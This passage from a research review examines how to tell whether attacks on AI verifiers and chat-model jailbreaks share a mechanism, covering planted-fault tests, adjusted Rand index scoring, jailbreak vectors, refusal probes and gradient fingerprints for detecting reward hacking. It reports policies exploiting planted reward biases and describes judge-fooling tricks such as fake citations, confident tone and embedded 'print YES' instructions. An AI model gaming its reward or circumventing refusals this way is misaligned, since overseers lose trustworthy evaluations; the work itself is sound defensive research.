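The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never exploited the blessings in the instruction data or the format in the health data, and Wang and colleagues suspect that both were too rare for the policy to discover. A test that used only the attacks a policy finds would therefore lack examples of some planted faults, so researchers should write attacks for every fault themselves.

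*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six exploited runs. This tested whether the agent could notice exploitation, but not whether it could sort attacks by cause, because each run had only one planted bias.

The ordinary score also has faults. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased only in the sense that it excludes the planted bonus. An attack written for one planted fault might also exploit a natural weakness of the judge, which would make its label incomplete.

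### Designing a test of response groups

Testing the grouping requires several faults in the same verifier. Researchers could plant three, write four attacks for each, and vary the wording and strength of the attacks independently of the fault. An analyst who doesn't know which fault each attack targets would then build the response profiles and cluster them.

Every verifier variant should contain all three faults, and the variants should differ in ordinary ways, such as random seed, base model or prompt. If the researchers switched individual faults on and off between variants, the answer would be directly visible in the profiles, and the test would be much easier than any real case.

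A fixed bonus like the one Wang and colleagues used would not work well here, because it would be the same in every variant. It would also be too easy to patch, since deleting it would remove the fault and change nothing else. Fine-tuning the verifiers on examples that reward each feature would work better. Each variant would then learn the faults to a different degree, and retraining would patch them as imprecisely as it does in practice.

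### Scoring the groups

We can score the analyst's groups by checking every pair of attacks. A pair is correct if the analyst put two attacks that exploit the same planted fault together, or put two that exploit different faults in separate groups. The share of correct pairs, called the Rand index, is too generous. If three attacks exploit a preference for length and three exploit trust in citations, nine of the 15 pairs have different faults. An analyst who put every attack in its own group would get those nine right and score 60% without identifying any attacks that share a fault.

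The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance:

ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*N* is the total number of pairs. Of these, *T* share a fault, *F* share a group and *S* share both. The value of *S* expected by chance is *E* = *T* × *F* / *N*, and *M* = (*T* + *F*) / 2. A perfect grouping scores 1, and random groups score 0 on average.

Suppose the analyst groups L1 with L2, and L3 with the three citation attacks. Six pairs of attacks share a fault, so *T* = 6. The first group contains one pair and the second contains six, so *F* = 7. Four pairs share both a fault and a group, so *S* = 4. This gives *E* = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 and *M* = 6.5, and the index is 1.2 / 3.7, or 0.32. The table compares this with other groupings.

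| Analyst's groups | *F* | *S* | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 L2 L3, C1 C2 C3 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| L1 L2 L3, C1 C2, C3 | 4 | 4 | 0.71 |
| L1 L2, L3 C1 C2 C3 | 7 | 4 | 0.32 |
| all six together | 15 | 6 | 0.00 |
| each attack alone | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| L1 C1, L2 C2, L3 C3 | 3 | 0 | −0.36 |

The last row shows what grouping by strength would produce if L1 and C1 were strong attacks, L2 and C2 moderate, and L3 and C3 weak.

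Six attacks are enough to illustrate the formula but too few to test a method. There are only ten ways to split six attacks into two groups of three, so a random split of that kind has a 1 in 10 chance of being perfect. Twelve attacks can form three groups of four in 5,775 ways, which reduces that chance to 1 in 5,775.

A single index also doesn't distinguish splitting one fault from merging two, so it helps to report both the share of grouped pairs that have the same fault (*S*/*F*) and the share of same-fault pairs that the analyst grouped (*S*/*T*). In the second row of the table, these are 100% and 67%, so the groups split one fault but merged none. In the third row, they are 57% and 67%, so the groups both split and merged faults. A developer using the second grouping would patch one weakness twice, while a developer using the third could overlook one.

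Large groups dominate all these measures because they contain the most pairs. In the cxxfilt data, bug B accounts for about 484 million pairs and bug G for one, so losing bug G would have almost no effect on the score. The researchers should also count how many planted faults have at least one group that contains only attacks on that fault. Attacks that exploit two faults need their own label, or a measure that allows overlapping groups, because the index assumes that each attack has exactly one cause.

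Van Tonder and colleagues, and Joshy and Le, compared their crash groups with known bugs, so this kind of check already exists for software. Roth and colleagues used planted faults to measure how often agents cheat, and Wang and colleagues used them to study when exploitation begins and how to detect it. None of these studies grouped attacks on a learned verifier by its responses and then checked the groups against planted faults, so they provide no error rate for that method.

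## From a shared response to a shared mechanism

Correctly grouping attacks by how the verifier responds doesn't show what else they have in common. People often call this common feature a shared mechanism, but the phrase can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

### Four meanings of "the same mechanism"

Two attacks may share a trigger, the feature of the input that causes the error. To test this, the analyst edits the attacks without changing the verifier. For example, ":" and "Thought process:", which both end in a colon, remained more effective after the Master-RM patch than two similar responses did. If the colon is the trigger, deleting it from "Thought process:" should weaken that attack, and adding one to an opener that has stopped working should make it work again.

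They may instead result from the same gap in the training data. A verifier that never saw an empty response labelled NO could accept both a blank space and an opener, although the two share no text. The analyst can test this by training several verifiers from one base model, some with the missing examples and some without, and checking whether both weaknesses appear only in those trained without them. Adding the examples to a finished verifier is a weaker test, because extra training can correct an error whatever its cause.

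A third possibility is that the attacks share an internal route, meaning that they change the verdict through the same sequence of activations inside the verifier. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each token in each of its layers. The analyst has to change the activations to test for a shared route, because similar activations are not enough to show one. One way is to run the verifier on an answer without the attack, copy a small part of the activations from that run into a run with the attack, and see whether the verdict returns to NO. If copying the same parts stops both attacks, in early layers as well as late ones, the attacks probably share a route.

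Finally, two attacks may take different routes through the verifier and share only the last step before the verdict. Changing the activations at that step then stops both, while changing activations at an earlier step stops only one.

An analyst can't assume that evidence for one of these is also evidence for the others. The blank space and the opener could result from the same gap in the training data but have separate triggers and routes.

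### Two routes to one final step

Two attacks may succeed and fail on the same verifiers because they share a mechanism, because they are similarly strong, or because several verifiers share a defence. The usual argument for a shared mechanism is that unrelated attacks would rarely match this well. But even after ruling out the other two explanations, the analyst knows only that the attacks have something in common, which may be just the last step in how they work.

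Suppose a judge has one internal signal that rises when an answer cites sources and another that rises when it sounds confident. A later step adds the two signals to estimate credibility, and a higher estimate makes the judge more likely to output YES. One attack adds a fake citation to a wrong answer, and another makes the answer sound confident. The table gives invented false-positive rates, in per cent.

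| Verifier | Fake citation | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80 | 76 |
| Judge 2, which gives credibility less weight | 45 | 41 |
| Judge 3, which gives it almost none | 6 | 5 |
| Judge 1, patched to ignore credibility | 4 | 4 |
| Judge 1, patched to check citations | 5 | 75 |
| Judge 1, patched to ignore tone | 79 | 6 |

The citation and tone attacks share a last step, the credibility step, but reach it by different routes. They have nearly the same profile on the three unpatched judges, they transfer together, and patching the credibility step reduces both by 95%. The separate routes show up only with the other two patches. The citation patch reduces the citation attack by 94% and the tone attack by 1%, and the tone patch does roughly the reverse.

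The two attacks have matching profiles because the three judges differ only in how much weight they give credibility, and the attacks' separate routes join before that weight is applied. A judge that had learned to check citations would have responded differently to the two attacks. Similar profiles are therefore evidence of a shared mechanism only for the parts of a verifier that vary among the judges being compared.

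Training the judge on wrong answers with fake citations might just reduce the weight it gives credibility, rather than teach it to check citations. That would also stop the tone attack and hide that the two routes are separate.

Any two successful attacks trivially share a last step, because both end with the judge printing YES. A claim that attacks share an earlier step is informative only if some other attacks bypass that step. For example, an answer that includes an instruction to print YES might work without affecting credibility. If the credibility patch leaves that attack working and the judge still accepts as many valid answers as before, the shared step is a real finding. If the patch stops every attack, it is probably too broad to isolate a shared step.

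Whether the attacks share a route or only a step also affects how to repair the judge. Unlike patching the two known routes, patching the credibility step would also stop attacks nobody has found yet, such as one that raises credibility through polished formatting. But credibility may also help the judge recognise good answers, so ignoring it could make the judge less accurate.

### One mechanism with two responses

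The opposite error is to see two mechanisms where there is one. Suppose a judge gives undeserved credit to any answer containing a claim that someone has already checked it. One attack adds a claim that a professor checked the answer, and another adds a claim that a committee approved it. Both raise the same internal signal, and each succeeds 70% of the time.

The developer then trains the judge on hundreds of wrong answers that mention professors. The judge learns to reject that wording, but the signal still works as before. The professor attack falls to 3%, while the committee attack stays near 70%. A patch made from answers that mention committees reduces the committee attack but not the professor attack. Cross-repair is close to zero in both directions, so an analyst who includes the patched judges as columns will put the attacks in separate groups, even though removing the signal would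 have stopped both.

Here, as with the citation and tone attacks, the profiles match on unpatched judges, and a patch against either attack leaves the other working. The analyst can tell the two cases apart by testing each patch on rewordings of its own target. If an answer that claims a teacher checked it still succeeds 65% of the time, the professor patch was too narrow to show that any two attacks are separate. The citation patch should stop fake citations in many formats and still leave the tone attack working.

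This test depends on what counts as a rewording, and the committee attack could be a rewording of the professor attack. The analyst can avoid this problem by changing the verifier's activations, because acting on the signal doesn't require deciding which wordings belong together.

### A direction that stops many jailbreaks

Some of the most detailed experiments of this kind concern jailbreaks, which turn a chat model's refusal into an answer much as an attack turns a judge's NO into a YES.

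In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked whether a change that undoes one type of jailbreak also undoes others. They used 26 types, 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. For each type that worked on a model, they compared the model's activations in a middle layer at the end of each of 282 requests, with and without the jailbreak. The average difference, called a jailbreak vector, describes how that type of jailbreak shifts the activations.

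They then selected 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted the vectors, one at a time, while the model responded. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded on the four models where at least 12 types worked. For the third column, they first removed each jailbreak vector's component along a "harmfulness" direction, calculated by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites.

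| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

The random vector stopped between 29% and 43% of the jailbreaks just by disturbing the model, but the jailbreak vectors stopped almost all of them. A vector built from one type of attack worked even against types whose text had nothing in common with it. The vector from GCG, which adds a string of gibberish to the request, stopped every example of every type on the three models where Ball and colleagues could build it.

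Adding a jailbreak vector, by contrast, made plain harmful requests succeed between 27% and 93% of the time, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. The vectors also point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66.

Subtracting a vector, like applying a patch, can have too broad an effect. On Qwen, where the method worked best, it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by as much as 16 percentage points. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence of a specific shared mechanism. The Vicuna models and MPT lost at most 2.8 points, so general damage is a less convincing explanation for their results. But MMLU does not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and a vector that made the model refuse more requests of every kind would also stop every type of jailbreak.

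As with cross-repair, the effects were not always equal in both directions. On Vicuna 7B, Ball and colleagues compared a role-play jailbreak with one that hides the request among harmless tasks. The role-play vector stopped all 20 hidden-request examples, but the hidden-request vector stopped only 13 of the 20 role-play examples. With 20 examples of each, the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

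The third column tests one explanation of what the jailbreaks share, that they make a request look less harmful to the model. On the Vicuna models, removing the harmfulness part of the jailbreak vectors eliminated about 70% of their advantage over a random vector. On Qwen it eliminated about half, and on MPT only 3%, so MPT's jailbreaks seem to share something other than this effect. Ball and colleagues caution that a single direction may not capture everything a model represents about harm, so the third column could still include some effect of harmfulness.

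The jailbreaks that reduced the harmfulness signal most were also not the ones that succeeded most often. On Qwen, one role-play jailbreak succeeded 96% of the time but reduced the signal relatively little. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the harmfulness signal is the main shared mechanism in most of these models but not the only one.

Results were similar on three Llama models, where 0% to 14% of jailbreaks still worked with the jailbreak vectors applied, compared with 57% to 85% with a random vector. But only two or three types of jailbreak worked well enough to test on each Llama model, so these results provide little evidence about how many types share a mechanism.

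### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations at the last token of a prompt whether the jailbreak would succeed. Some probes were linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations, and others were small neural networks.

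When the training and test prompts came from the same methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Guessing would be right half the time. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods, trained each probe on nine of them and tested it on the tenth. Average accuracy in this test was typically under 70%, many probes did worse than guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. Accuracy stayed consistently higher only on a Mistral model without explicit safety training.

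They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit separate features of the model. However, a probe can fail on a new method for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. On Qwen2.5-7B, the median method succeeded 10% of the time and the best succeeded more than 60% of the time. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well by recognising which method a prompt used. Recognising methods would not help with one missing from the training data, even if all ten methods worked the same way.

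The probes could also have learned the right pattern but use the wrong cut-off. If a new method shifts every prompt's activations by the same amount, a probe might still rank the prompts correctly but label them all as successes. AUROC, computed within the new method, measures how well the probe ranks prompts, so it would distinguish a wrong cut-off from a real failure to generalise.

To test for causes, Kirch and colleagues changed the activations in the direction that a probe associated with jailbreak success or failure. The most effective changes nearly doubled the rate at which models answered harmful requests, or reduced it about as much as a round of safety training did. This shows that the probes had found features that affect refusal, but not that each jailbreak uses different ones, because these probes were trained on all the methods together. The changes also worked on 100 requests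 with no jailbreak, which would be surprising if every feature belonged to one method. Kirch and colleagues accept that there might be universal features their probes could not detect.

### Whether both results can be right

The two studies used mostly different models, but both included Llama 3.2 3B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. A shared late step with different triggers might explain it. Suppose every jailbreak lowers the same refusal signal *r* and also raises its own signal, *u*₁ for the first jailbreak and *u*₂ for the second. A successful attempt raises the jailbreak's own signal from 0 to 1 and lowers *r* from 1 to 0, while a failed attempt moves each by only 0.2.

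The successful shifts are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) in the order *u*₁, *u*₂, *r*. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, close to the averages that Ball and colleagues found. Subtracting the first shift from a successful attempt with the second jailbreak returns *r* to 1, so the model refuses. But a linear probe trained on the first jailbreak would give *u*₁ and *r* equal weight, because they predict success equally well. Because *u*₁ never rises with the second jailbreak, the probe would classify every attempt with it as a failure and be right only half the time. The same late step would explain both why the intervention works and why the probe fails.

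The problem with this explanation is that Kirch and colleagues trained their probes on nine methods, not one. *r* predicts success for all nine, while each *u* predicts it for only one. The linear probe that separates successes from failures by the widest margin would therefore give *r* nine times as much weight as each *u* and classify the tenth method perfectly. The explanation works only if the shared signal is much noisier than in this example, or if the probes relied on recognising the method.

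A better explanation may be that the studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks that succeeded with jailbreaks that failed. If every attempt lowers *r* by the same amount, and success depends on something specific to the method, a probe cannot use *r* to tell successes from failures, but restoring *r* would still stop the successes. This explanation also fits Ball and colleagues' finding that the size of the drop in harmfulness does not match how often a jailbreak succeeds. Confirming it would require both comparisons on the same prompts and models, which the published results do not provide.

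Other work supports a shared late step for some jailbreaks but not all. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three chat models represent the harmfulness of a request mainly at its last token, and the decision to refuse a few tokens later, where the chat format marks the end of the user's turn. To separate the two, the researchers asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction made the models tend to say that it could. Adding the refusal direction made them tend to answer "No", which was correct but could also be a refusal. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal without reversing the judgement of harm.

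Ball and colleagues checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless requests. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction causes refusals, so this check can't tell the two apart. The suppressed harmfulness that Ball and colleagues reported could therefore be partly suppressed refusal.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found a similar split among attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Jailbreak templates suppress some heads, while others still represent the harmful content. Intervening on just eight of the suppressed heads raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 0% to more than 95%. Losing those heads is therefore enough to prevent refusal, but jailbreaks may not all work by suppressing them. The main experiments used models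 of 7 to 8 billion parameters and covered only attention heads.

The strongest evidence against a single late step comes from *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B just before it responded to successful jailbreaks.

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | present | suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | suppressed | present |
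| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | suppressed | suppressed |

All three jailbreaks end with the model answering, but PAIR does so with the refusal signal still active. So a low refusal signal at the end of the prompt can't be the step that all jailbreaks share. They might share a later step, since DAN and PAIR look alike once the model starts responding, but by then it has already begun to comply. *NeuroBreak* (2025), which describes a tool for inspecting such failures, reports a similar division. An expert who used the tool concluded that three jailbreaks built on fixed templates share a failure pathway, while TAP, which rewrites the request as PAIR does, takes a different one. This is one expert's reading, so it adds only a little support.

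Chua and colleagues also found that one repair can stop attacks that produce different internal states. They fine-tuned the model so that both signals rise together on harmful requests, before and during the response. Average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its original level on both of their main models. After the fine-tuning, DAN and PAIR prompts produced the same pattern of signals in Llama as ordinary harmful requests. From the success rates alone, an analyst might have concluded that the jailbreaks worked through the same mechanism. The fine-tuning also trained the model directly to refuse harmful requests, so coupling the two signals may not account for all of the improvement.

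### Gradient fingerprints of reward hacking

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* is the closest work on the internals of policies that exploit a flawed reward. Its method, GRIFT, uses gradients from the policy, not the verifier. For each response, GRIFT calculates how the weights of small adapters added to five of the policy's layers would have to change to make that response more likely. It compresses the result into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. K-means then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and a strong language model labels one cluster as hacking based on 16 central examples from each.

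The researchers planted a loophole in maths and programming tasks by hiding the correct answer in the prompt. To test whether a response depended on the hidden answer, they replaced that answer with a wrong one. If the policy then failed, they counted the original response as hacking. The third task, multiple-choice logic puzzles, had no planted answer, so they had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning supported the choice.

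Gradients contained information that was missing from the wording. Early in training on maths, GRIFT's F1 score, which reflects both missed hacks and false alarms, was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for clustering text embeddings and 0.66 for clustering the policy's activations. Using GRIFT to choose correct responses for further training raised accuracy on the maths problems without the loophole from 30.5% to 37.1%, while choosing them at random raised it to 32.0%. In programming, GRIFT raised accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while random choice lowered it to 15.9%. The gradient fingerprints are therefore useful for filtering, even if they do not reveal a cause.

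The clusters are much weaker evidence of cause. In programming, the language model judged at least 94% of the central examples in one cluster to be honest, on average. When the researchers replaced the hidden answer, only 55% to 59% of that cluster passed as honest. That was still well above the other cluster's rate of about 9%, but an analyst who attributed the whole cluster to one cause would have been wrong about more than 40% of it. On maths, the F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.16 once hacking made up about 92% of responses, probably because k-means tends to split data into groups of more equal size.

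Each experiment also had only one loophole, so GRIFT had to separate hacking from honest work but not one kind of hacking from another. Even if it could distinguish kinds of hacking, two responses with similar fingerprints might exploit different weaknesses in the verifier, because the fingerprints describe the policy. An analyst could calculate similar fingerprints for the verifier, using the gradient of its verdict on each attack, and add them to the response profiles. These would still show only which attacks look alike inside the verifier. In the maths and programming tasks, the evidence of cause came from replacing the hidden answer, not from the gradients.

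### What each combination of evidence supports

The table gives the strongest claim about two attacks that each combination of evidence supports. It assumes that the analyst has corrected the profiles for attack strength, used dissimilar verifiers with varied defences, and confirmed that each patch is narrow but still stops close rewordings of its target. None of the combinations establishes a shared trigger or a shared gap in the training data, because testing for those requires editing the attacks or retraining the verifier on controlled data.

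| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Similar profiles on one set of verifiers | The attacks behave alike on these verifiers and are worth testing with the same patch. |
| Similar profiles and joint transfer to new verifiers | The attacks probably depend on something in common, which may be only a last step. |
| Similar profiles and joint transfer, but no cross-repair in either direction | The attacks probably take separate routes, which may meet at a late step. |
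| Cross-repair in one direction only | The untargeted attack depends on something that the patch changed. |
| Mutual cross-repair, but different profiles | The attacks probably share a weakness on the patched verifier, but perhaps not on others. |
| Similar profiles, joint transfer and mutual cross-repair | The attacks probably share a weakness on several verifiers, but its place inside them is unknown. |
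| A late internal change that stops both attacks but spares unrelated attacks and valid answers | The attacks share a late step on that verifier. |
| Equally specific internal changes, both early and late, that each stop both attacks | The attacks probably share an internal route on that verifier. |
| All of the above agreeing, with the internal changes repeated on several verifiers | The attacks probably share an internal route on those verifiers. |
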